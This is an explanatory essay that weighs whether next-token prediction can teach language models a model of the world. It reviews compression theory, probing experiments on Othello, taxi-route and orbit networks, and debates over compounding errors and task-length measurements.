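# Is next-token prediction enough for a model to learn an understanding of the world?

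## What does next-token prediction ask of a model, and why might that require a model of the world?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token that might come next, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It learns to do this by training on next-token prediction. At each position in existing text, a training program compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the network's internal weights to make that token more probable. The penalty at each position, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. With base-2 logarithms the loss is in bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, one quarter gives 2 bits, and certainty gives 0.

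Developers call this stage pretraining. In the next stage, post-training, they reward the network for its answers or actions rather than for matching existing text. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the network tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Safe Superintelligence, guessed from talk on social media that developers already used more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. So when a leading system of 2026 proves a theorem or repairs a program, we cannot tell from that alone what it learned from prediction.

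"Understanding the world" is also ambiguous. It can mean tracking the state of some domain, such as the position on a chessboard after twenty moves. It can mean knowing what words refer to, which the linguist Emily Bender argues cannot be learned from text alone. Or it can mean predicting the results of actions, including actions that no text describes. Zhu (2026) argues in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that standard pretraining does not guarantee this ability for unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions. Tracking a domain and predicting the results of actions both require a world model, meaning an internal representation of a domain's state and how that state changes, which the network uses to produce its outputs.

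The claim in dispute is that a network trained only to predict tokens must, if it predicts well enough, come to contain such a model. (Yann LeCun's best-known objection, that errors compound as a model writes token by token, concerns generation.)

### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever gave the best-known version in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, in a conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive that *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) transcribes. Set out in steps, with the unspoken second one supplied, it runs:

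1. People write what they write because of facts, events, motives and feelings. Text is "a projection of the world".
2. These causes leave regularities in text that surface statistics, such as which words tend to follow which, capture only in part.
3. A predictor lowers its loss by capturing regularities. Once it has used up the superficial ones, it can improve further only by representing the process that produced the text.
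4. The lower the loss, therefore, the more faithful the representation.
5. So a network that predicts text well enough has learned a world model.

His example is a detective novel. On the last page the detective says, "The culprit's name is", and the next token is the name. A model that has not followed the plot might give the right name a probability of 0.02, for a loss of 5.6 bits on that token. A model that has narrowed the field to two equally likely suspects has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gives the culprit 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits. Guessing confidently without evidence does not help, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on the butler and gives the real murderer 0.01 has a loss of 6.6 bits. The model whose probabilities match the real odds given the clues has the lowest average loss.

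Sutskever had used the same example the year before, in Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). He cautioned there that understanding is "a bit of a nebulous concept" and hard to measure directly, while anyone can measure how well a network guesses the next word. Prediction is therefore a measurable stand-in for understanding. He went further in a March 2023 conversation with Patel, saying that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it, and that a good enough predictor could even extrapolate how a person wiser than anyone who exists would behave.

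Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who taught Sutskever in Toronto, said on *60 Minutes* in October 2023 that to predict the next word, a system has to understand the sentence so far. This is step 3 without its important qualification, "once it has used up the superficial ones".

### Prediction as compression

Sutskever often says that a predictor compresses its data, and this is literally true. A method called arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to compress text. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the slice belonging to the actual token, divides that slice in the same way for the second token, and so on to the end of the text. Two tokens with probabilities of one half and one quarter leave a slice one eighth wide, and it takes about 3 bits to name a number inside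 it. A decoder with the same model can retrace the divisions and recover the text exactly. The length of the code for the whole text is within a bit or two of the sum of the losses. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) write in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that current language-model training has a maximum-compression objective.

One of their co-authors, Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind, has long argued that compressing well and behaving intelligently are closely bound up. The theory behind his view goes back to Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. Solomonoff's ideal predictor mixes the forecasts of every program that could be written, and gives a program *q* of length ℓ(*q*) bits the weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so that each extra bit of length halves a program's say. The probability it assigns to a text *x* is

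S(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) · *q*(*x*), summed over all programs *q*.

Since the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, it follows that

−log₂ S(*x*) ≤ −log₂ *q*(*x*) + ℓ(*q*).

Now let *q* be the true source of the text. The ideal predictor's total loss exceeds *q*'s by at most the length of *q*'s program, however long the text is. If *q* can be described in 10,000 bits, the excess over a billion tokens averages at most 0.00001 bits per token. Because the predictor favours short explanations, it can't predict much worse than *q* for long if the world that produced the text has a short explanation.

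This theorem is the most rigorous support for the argument, but it applies to an ideal predictor. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, which consults every possible program. The bound on its errors also gets weaker as the shortest program that could generate the data gets longer, and nobody knows how long that program would be for human history, the source of human writing. Finally, the theorem limits prediction errors but does not describe what a finite network will represent internally.

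Hutter turned the idea into a contest, the Hutter Prize, in 2006. It now has a fund of 500,000 euros and pays for smaller and smaller compressed versions of a fixed extract of English Wikipedia, currently the first billion bytes. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total.

Delétang and colleagues measured how well language models compress data. They took a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech, and compared ordinary compressors with a tiny network trained only on Wikipedia and with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained mainly on text. The figures are compressed size as a percentage of the original.

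| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| Network of 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

(The abstract gives Chinchilla 43.4 on images and 16.4 on speech; either pair of figures beats the specialised formats, including the audio format FLAC at 30.3.) The small network more than doubled the size of the images. Chinchilla shrank them, although it had been trained on hardly any, by picking up regularities in the 2,048 bytes it could process at a time. This is good evidence that large-scale text prediction produces a general ability to find patterns, but weaker evidence that it produces knowledge about the world, since one can compress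 a row of pixels without knowing what the photograph shows.

The following year, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) linked compression to ability in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They measured how many bits per character 31 public models from different developers needed to encode web pages, code and mathematics papers too recent to be in their training data. They then compared these figures with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher, with a correlation of −0.93, and a straight line predicted a model's average score to within about 3 percentage points. They tested only models that had no training after pretraining, so reinforcement learning did not affect the result. The correlation was much weaker when the text and the benchmark covered different subjects, such as when they compared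 mathematics scores with compression of general web text.

A closer look at code found a curve instead of a straight line. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) at first found no clear relation between prediction and test scores among several newer coding models. They then gave every model a short round of extra training so that all would answer in the same format, and tested them across many programming languages and tasks. This time they found a strong correlation (−0.956), but with the logarithm of the score. They suggest that the earlier line was the tail of this curve. Either way, better predictors do better on tests, as Sutskever's step 4 leads one to expect. We would also expect this if larger models simply got better at many separate things at once.

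### Does a huge model really compress anything?

The last column of the table points to an objection. Chinchilla's parameters, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes, and the text it compressed took up one. A receiver would need the model to unpack the file, so if we count the model's size, the "compression" makes the text 140 times larger. A big enough network might score well by storing its training text rather than by discovering the regularities that Hutter and Sutskever have in mind.

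Online coding, also called prequential coding, addresses much of this. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training recipe. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the untrained network's poor predictions. The receiver decodes it, and both train on it in the same way, so their networks stay identical. The second batch then takes slightly fewer bits to encode, and the process continues through the data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the sender never has to send the parameters, because the receiver reproduces them by training. The total message length is the length of the training recipe plus the sum of the losses, each measured before the network has trained on that batch. Memorising a passage therefore shortens the message only if that passage, or something like it, appears again.

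This measure doesn't count a network's raw size, but the code still includes every unpredictable detail of the data. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) removes those details too. A student network proposes its own training samples, a teacher network picks among them, and the code records only the picks, which take many bits only where the two networks disagree. Models trained with an efficient balance of size and data came to around 1 bit per parameter, and at equal loss the larger models had shorter codes. Counting parameters therefore overstates what a network has stored, so size is not a general argument against the compression view.

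What remains is not necessarily knowledge of the world, because a code length measures how much a network has learned but not what it has learned. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* uses "information absorbed" to mean only predictive compression, "not semantic or representation-level information".

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that predicting text can require more intelligence than writing it. He was answering a common reply to Sutskever, that a network trained to imitate people can at best contain what people put into their writing. His example is a web page that lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. The person who made the page only had to choose the primes and multiply them, which is easy,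 but a predictor sees the product first and has to factor it. Nobody, including Yudkowsky, expects a language model to do this for very large primes.

The detective novel has the same asymmetry. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier version of Sutskever's example and remarks that the author may have picked the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards. The reader has to reason backwards from the clues. The paper describes two small experiments on this difference between generating data and predicting it. In the first, a program took a random string of 32 bits, applied a simple scrambling rule four times, and gave the network the result along with the original string, with a few of the string's bits hidden. Such data is trivial to generate, but to predict it well the network had to work out which values of the hidden bits fitted the output so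 far, and the computing power needed to learn this grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits. In the second, the data came from a random process over eight symbols, and the network was given only some of the transition probabilities. It learned to use those and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence, though the program that generated the data did no such estimation.

So prediction can produce abilities that the source of the data never used. But the scrambling experiment also shows that when reasoning backwards takes a lot of computation, the resources the network needs to learn it soon become prohibitive.

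*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, makes the related argument that a pretrained model is best seen as a simulator of whatever processes produce text, and that the characters in its output are things it simulates. On this view, the model may know far more than the character it is writing, so a wrong answer from the character doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the right one.

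### From the ideal predictor to a real one

These arguments are all about what an excellent predictor would need. A real network starts with no knowledge and learns whatever lowers its loss soonest. In the detective novel, it can lower its loss a lot without using the clues to work out who the culprit is. Dividing the probability equally among ten characters reduces the loss on the culprit's name from 5.6 bits to 3.3. Learning that crime writers seldom make the first suspect guilty reduces it a little more, and having trained on a review that reveals the ending removes nearly all of it.

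That leaves little for real detective work to improve. Going from 3.3 bits to 0.15 saves about 3 bits once, or about 0.00003 bits per token in a novel of 100,000 tokens. Defenders can fairly answer that following motives and evidence also helps predict court reports, emails and history books, so the savings add up across trillions of training tokens. Step 3 of the argument assumes that they add up to enough for a model to learn this skill, even though simpler habits also help everywhere, but that has to be tested by experiment.

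Finzi and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that a low loss is enough to establish whether a network has learned a model of the world. They trained networks on chess games written with either the moves or the final board position first. The networks given the board first had a higher training loss, but were clearly better afterwards at judging which side stood to win and equally good at chess puzzles. They also trained networks to predict a row of cells many steps ahead, with each step following the same simple rule. A network that had to answer directly learned increasingly elaborate regularities about the shapes that drift across the row. With enough computing power, a network that worked through the intermediate steps suddenly did better, probably because it had found the rule itself. Networks can therefore learn quite different internal models from the same data, depending partly on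 the available computing power.

Sutskever has become more guarded about what training yields. In November 2025 he told Patel that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this very fundamental. His example was a coding assistant that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. A fifteen-year-old, he said, has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows far less, but knows it more deeply and would not make such mistakes. He partly blamed reinforcement learning aimed too narrowly at benchmarks, so his criticism was not about pretraining alone, which he still described as an attempt to capture "the whole world as projected by people onto text". But he also found it very hard to tell how a model relies on its pretraining data, and said a mistake could occur because the data happened to give that case little support. Such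 mistakes would be expected both from a predictor that had learned many local regularities and from one with a real but patchy model of the world.

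## Do trained predictors turn out to contain models of the world?

To check whether a network has learned a model of some world, researchers need to know what the correct model looks like. Most experiments therefore use small worlds with known rules, such as a board game, a street map or a planet circling a sun. The researchers train a network only to predict sequences from one of these worlds, then look for a model of that world inside the network.

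### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Each token represented the square played in one move. The model was never shown a board or given the rules, or even the fact that discs have colours. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of 0.02% on games it had never seen.

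The team then looked for a representation of the board inside the network using a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes). They recorded activations partway through many games, trained the probe to classify each square as empty, black or white, and tested it on positions not used to train it. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained copy of the network, so the low error depended on what the network had learned in training.

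A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, let the network finish its computation, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, where the network can't have relied on anything memorised from its training.

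Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represented the board more simply than it had seemed. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, had done badly at telling black from white. When they trained it to tell "mine" from "yours" instead, its accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. They could then flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a vector to the activations at each layer. Late in the game, the network often computed the legal moves before it had finished computing the board, so it probably uses shortcuts as well, but editing the board representation still changed its moves in those cases.

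Othello-GPT refutes the claim that next-token prediction can only produce surface statistics, but it doesn't show how often training produces something better. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests chess networks against an adversary that plays legal moves chosen to push the network into an illegal one. None of the networks was very reliable, regardless of the games or training recipe used. The experiments also cast doubt on whether the board states that probes find in the networks cause their moves.

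There is less evidence for language models trained on ordinary text. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that such models represent space and time. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as showing that projecting a model's internal vectors onto a suitable plane can reveal a map of the world. Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. The Othello result therefore doesn't depend on one small network. But these models learned from Othello games, so we still don't know how well a model tracks a situation it has only read about in prose.

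### The taxi network's impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proved that a network has completely recovered a world's rules if it always allows every legal next token and no illegal one. They also showed that nearly meeting this standard guarantees very little. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program with no information about the board can pick columns at random and still make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are rarely full.

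They therefore tested longer sequences. Two routes that end in the same place should allow the same continuations, while routes that end in different places should differ in at least one, even if the same next step is legal from both.

They used Manhattan, with its 4,580 intersections, as the world, and turned taxi rides into lists of compass directions, each beginning with an origin and a destination. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from slightly varied shortest routes and a third from random wandering. Nearly 100% of the turns the networks predicted were legal, and the first network found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. But on the test of whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes to the same place, the first network scored 0.10 out of 1, the second 0.05 and the third 0.50.

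The researchers then drew the street map that the third network's routes implied. It had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes, at the same rate as the network made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

The networks handled detours very differently. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's turns with random legal ones, its share of valid rides fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-wandering network still produced valid rides 74% of the time when they replaced 75% of its turns.

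Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-wandering network and found an accurate map. From its activations they could reliably read off the taxi's position at 99.6% of intersections and, for 89% of legal moves, which intersection came next. To test whether the network used the map, they subtracted the vector for the taxi's true position and added the vector for another intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then chose the correct move from the new position. It never chose that move without the edit, and it chose it 8% of the time with the vectors of random intersections.

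Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal turns to how the network stores its map. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a space of far fewer dimensions, so the signal for one intersection partly activates others. The signal for the true position weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still far from its destination. That situation made up 0.1% of ordinary driving and 5.4% of the test that had produced the impossible map. The signal for a wrong intersection is then sometimes the strongest, and the network makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. These errors cluster on hard rides, which may be why random mistakes at the same rate gave a tidier map. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

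So this network's impossible map reflected its driving errors and was a poor guide to what it had learned. The original verdict holds up much better for the other two networks, which were trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read off only 13% and 17% of intersections from them.

The same training objective thus produced a map from random routes but not from shortest routes. The random routes also provided more data, at 4.7 billion tokens. But the varied shortest routes came to 1.7 billion tokens, against 120 million for the plain ones, and produced a map that was hardly any better, so variety seems to matter more than volume. Vafa and colleagues found a similar split in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed their tests and one trained on championship games did not. Vafa explained in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't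 have a coherent understanding of the world* that random players make the bad moves that champions avoid, so the network is trained on the full range of possible moves. This matters for Sutskever's argument because people write with a purpose, as champions play to win, though human writing is far more varied than taxi routes and includes plenty of mistakes.

### Planets, forces and ellipses

Someone who understands how a world works should be able to learn new facts about it quickly. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this idea, called an inductive bias probe, which examines a network's outputs rather than its activations. In the simplest version, the researchers give every state of the world an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and train the network a little further on a few sequences, each labelled by the state it leads to. They then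 check how the network labels other sequences, and repeat the process with many different labellings. A network that organises its knowledge by state should give the same label to sequences that lead to the same state, and often give different labels to sequences that lead to different states.

Researchers trained a network of 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, with each coordinate of a planet's position sorted into one of 7,000 bins. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it further on simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine the next position under Newton's laws. But the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

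The researchers also trained the network to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. They then used a program that searches for formulas to find the one that best described the network's answers. For one sample of solar systems, it returned cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance, and it returned a different formula for each of the other four samples. The network may not have contained these formulas, since the program returns a formula even when there is no law to find. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true state, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

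In Othello, the same test showed that networks tend to group positions by their legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still drew a board with the right set of legal moves. On their two measures, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on Othello games did no better than one without that training. These results are compatible with the Othello-GPT interventions, which showed that a network uses the board for the task it was trained on, but they show that such knowledge may not carry over to a new task.

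*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why the network also represents squares that don't affect the next move. Two indirect training signals contribute. A transformer reuses what it computed for earlier tokens when it predicts later ones, so an error on a later move also adjusts those earlier computations. It also uses the same weights at every position, so a skill learned at one point in the game is available at all the others. Rofin and colleagues found that squares which do affect the next move get a direct training signal as well, and that the network represents them more accurately. When they blocked the indirect signal from later tokens while training small language models on children's stories, the loss rose by about 30%. "Next-token prediction" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because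 the training also rewards computing information that will be needed later.

Liu and colleagues replied to the orbit experiment by changing the set-up. They pointed out that sorting coordinates into 7,000 bins hides which bins are close together in space, so the network has to learn the geometry from scratch, which the original network had done only roughly. Using fewer bins helped, as did giving the network the coordinates as plain numbers. With plain numbers, small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, but adding noise to the positions during training largely fixed this.

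Even then, the forces did not appear clearly until Liu and colleagues shortened the network's attention window, the number of past positions it can see. With a window of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly and the forces less well. With a window of two, it was the other way round. This makes sense, because for a short time step Δ,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δ² × acceleration.

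A network that sees only two of a planet's positions has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, to predict the next one. If it sees a hundred, it can fit a curve through them and extend it. Johannes Kepler similarly described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force.

The ellipse-fitting network also predicted better, so the lower loss went with the less general of two correct models. This is a problem for the idea that better prediction leads to deeper understanding. However, Liu and colleagues' reply used simpler orbits, relied on linear probes, and did not include the inductive bias test. It therefore showed that the forces were present in the activations, but not that the network could apply them to a new task.

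### Facts that follow from other facts

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested whether networks can infer moves they were not shown. For example, if turning left takes you from state 2 to state 1, and turning right undoes turning left, then turning right must take you from 1 to 2. The researchers built worlds of 1,024 states and trained networks on short paths that left out some of the moves that could be inferred by applying a rule to the moves shown.

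Suppose a path runs from state 2, left to state 1, then left again to state 7. In ordinary next-state training, the network is given "2, left" and predicts 1, then is given "2, left, 1, left" and predicts 7. It can make the second prediction from "1, left" alone, ignoring the start of the path. In what Detkov and Thomson call compositional training, the network still has to predict 1 after the first move, but the 1 is then removed from its input. It has to predict 7 from "2, left, left", so it must work out the middle state internally and continue from there.

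When the intermediate states were shown, the networks learned every move in the training data but did no better than chance on moves the data only implied. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training made no difference. When the intermediate states were hidden, accuracy averaged 96% on three kinds of rule: one action undoing another, two actions giving the same result in either order, and two actions in a row equalling a third. This held for several types of network. No network learned that repeating an action a certain number of times leads back to the start. After training on two-move paths, networks correctly inferred 95% of the facts that followed in one step, but only 49% of those that depended on another implied fact. Training on four-move paths raised the 49% to 95%.

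The team then tried this on language models with between 270 million and 4 billion parameters, using family relationships and other facts about people with invented names. Here they kept next-token prediction throughout and changed only the wording of the training text. One version had sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and the other had "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both also stated the individual facts. When asked for Dana's grandparent, models trained on the first version were right about 1% of the time, and models trained on the second were right 73% of the time.

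Part of this gain comes from a shortcut, since the second version states the answer outright and a model only has to learn that a parent's parent is a grandparent. When Detkov and Thomson removed such sequences from one of their artificial worlds, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%, still far above the 0% they got when the middle states were shown. Neither wording enabled the language models to infer from "Dana's parent is Ines" that Ines's child is Dana. The difficulty seems to be that a parent can have several children. In an artificial family tree, giving each parent a 10% chance of a second child cut accuracy from 99% to 63%.

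The language experiment shows that next-token prediction doesn't by itself prevent a model from combining facts. The result depended on whether the model could predict the text without combining them. More explicit text worked worse because it supplied the intermediate step that the model would otherwise have had to work out. Ordinary writing often skips steps, so pretraining must include a good deal of practice at working them out, but nobody chose the text to cover every kind of rule.

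### Marcus's case

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks such gaps are the central problem with today's AI. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (June 2025), he argued that the reasoning failures researchers had documented were only part of this deeper fault. He uses "robust model" to mean a lasting internal record of the things in a situation, which a system updates as the situation changes and consults before it acts. His opening example is an AI-generated video of two men playing chess, in which one reaches across the board and slides his opponent's pawn sideways several squares.

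The video is weak evidence about next-token prediction, because most video generators learn by removing noise from images instead. The reasoning failures are also a weaker argument now that leading systems prove theorems. Chess played by language models is a better test, because the internet is full of chess games and explanations of the rules, and the complaint still seems to hold there in 2026. *ChessBench* (2026), a July summary of a chess benchmark, reports that frontier language models still make illegal moves. It reports that 8% of Claude Opus's moves were legal, and 73% when the model received a list of the legal moves. Claude wrote the summary, which attributes the illegal moves to a faulty internal model of the board. But choosing from a list requires no model of the board, so the 27% of moves that were still illegal must have had some other cause.

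One answer to Marcus is that a language model can hand such tasks to other software. IBM's *An Atari game from 1979 "wrecked" ChatGPT in chess* makes this point about ChatGPT's loss to a primitive chess program. That may solve the practical problem, but it doesn't support the claim that prediction alone is enough, because the other software would be keeping track of the board.

Another answer is that people don't meet Marcus's standard either. *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Astral Codex Ten's reply to his earlier tests of GPT models, argues that humans have messy habits of thought that approximate a world model when they work well, and it compares GPT's answers with a five-year-old's. This is a fair reply to the argument that a system that makes absurd mistakes can't have any world model. It is less convincing about chess, where competent players almost never make illegal moves.

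The taxi network shows how both sides can be partly right. It had an accurate map and used it, but it made an illegal turn in about one ride in twelve on the test that produced the impossible map. By Marcus's standard that is a failure, because the network loses track of its position. But someone judging it only by its driving would have wrongly concluded that it had no map.

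## Do errors in generated text compound, and would another training objective do better?

Small error rates like the taxi network's matter more as tasks get longer. Yann LeCun, a neural-network pioneer then at Meta, based his best-known objection to language models on this fact. The objection concerns autoregressive generation, in which a model writes one token at a time, each based on all the text before it, including the model's own earlier output.

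LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, pictures all possible token sequences as a tree in which the correct answers form one small part. Suppose each new token has a probability *e* of leaving that part. An answer of *n* tokens then stays inside it with probability

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*.

LeCun concludes that autoregressive models "are doomed" without a major redesign. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that if *e*, the chance of error per token, is 1%, the chance that the text is still correct halves about every 70 tokens. If *e* is 0.1%, it halves about every 700. Even at 0.1%, a 2,000-token answer would be entirely correct only about 14% of the time. A 100,000-token program would be correct at least half the time only if *e* were no more than about 7 in a million.

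### When is an error fatal?

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that *e* is the same at every position, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one.

Whether a model can recover from a false step depends partly on what counts as a correct answer. If a correct answer may include a false step that is later corrected, the model can still reach one after making a mistake. Miranda suggests modelling generation as a process that can go off track and get back on. If each step has a 1% chance of going off track and a 10% chance of recovering, the process is on track about 91% of the time, however long it runs. Miranda proposes testing whether this describes real systems better than LeCun's formula, particularly when a program checks their output, but reports no results yet.

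Errors are also unlikely to be equally probable everywhere, because grammar or the preceding words largely determine many tokens. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. They propose one error rate for the *k* key tokens and a much lower one for the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*_key)^*k* · (1 − *e*_non)^(*n* − *k*).

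If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens, with a 1% error rate on those and almost no errors elsewhere, it has about a 40% chance of being correct. With a 1% error rate on every token, the chance would be 0.004%. But if key tokens remain 9% of the text as it grows, the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially, only more slowly. It avoids exponential decline only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues assume but have not measured.

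*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that how much errors accumulate depends on the kind of text. The accumulated error has an upper limit when tokens depend mainly on their neighbours, but it cannot fall below a certain level when they depend on distant tokens. Occasional checks by a perfect verifier reduce the accumulated error. Majumdar treats code as text with mainly local dependencies and creative writing as text with distant ones, but a line of code can easily depend on a definition a thousand lines earlier.

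### Adding up numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how errors build up in a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words paired with numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn it received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

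The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so earlier mistakes were not counted again. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free record, but their accuracy also fell when the record contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes. LeCun's formula leaves out this effect, so it underestimated how often these models would make errors.

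Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. One possible reason is that post-training weakened their tendency to continue whatever pattern they see. Another is that they no longer see their reasoning from earlier turns, so they start fresh each turn. Removing earlier turns from the record also helped models that do not reason, which fits the second explanation.

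The researchers then asked for many additions in a single turn and looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without writing out any steps, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, could add over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, and GPT-5 could add 2,176. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result implies an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per addition. These models all write one token at a time, so autoregressive generation alone cannot explain why some failed so early. However, this task is unusually easy for a long task, since the numbers can be added in any order and the model never has to decide what to do next.

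LeCun's formula also implies that small improvements in accuracy pay off greatly. The length at which a model's success rate falls to *s* is

*n* = ln *s* / ln(1 − *e*).

Cutting *e* from 1% to 0.1% therefore raises the length at which a model succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693. The formula sets a limit for any fixed error rate, but it gives no reason to think error rates will stop falling.

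### How long are the tasks that models can finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted as the time a human expert needs. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

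*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that treating the human times differently changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in them could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

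METR's earlier results also suggest that failures do not come mainly from independent slips. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If each attempt had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded all six times on only about 1 task in 64. Its success evidently depended much more on what the task required than on the number of chances to slip.

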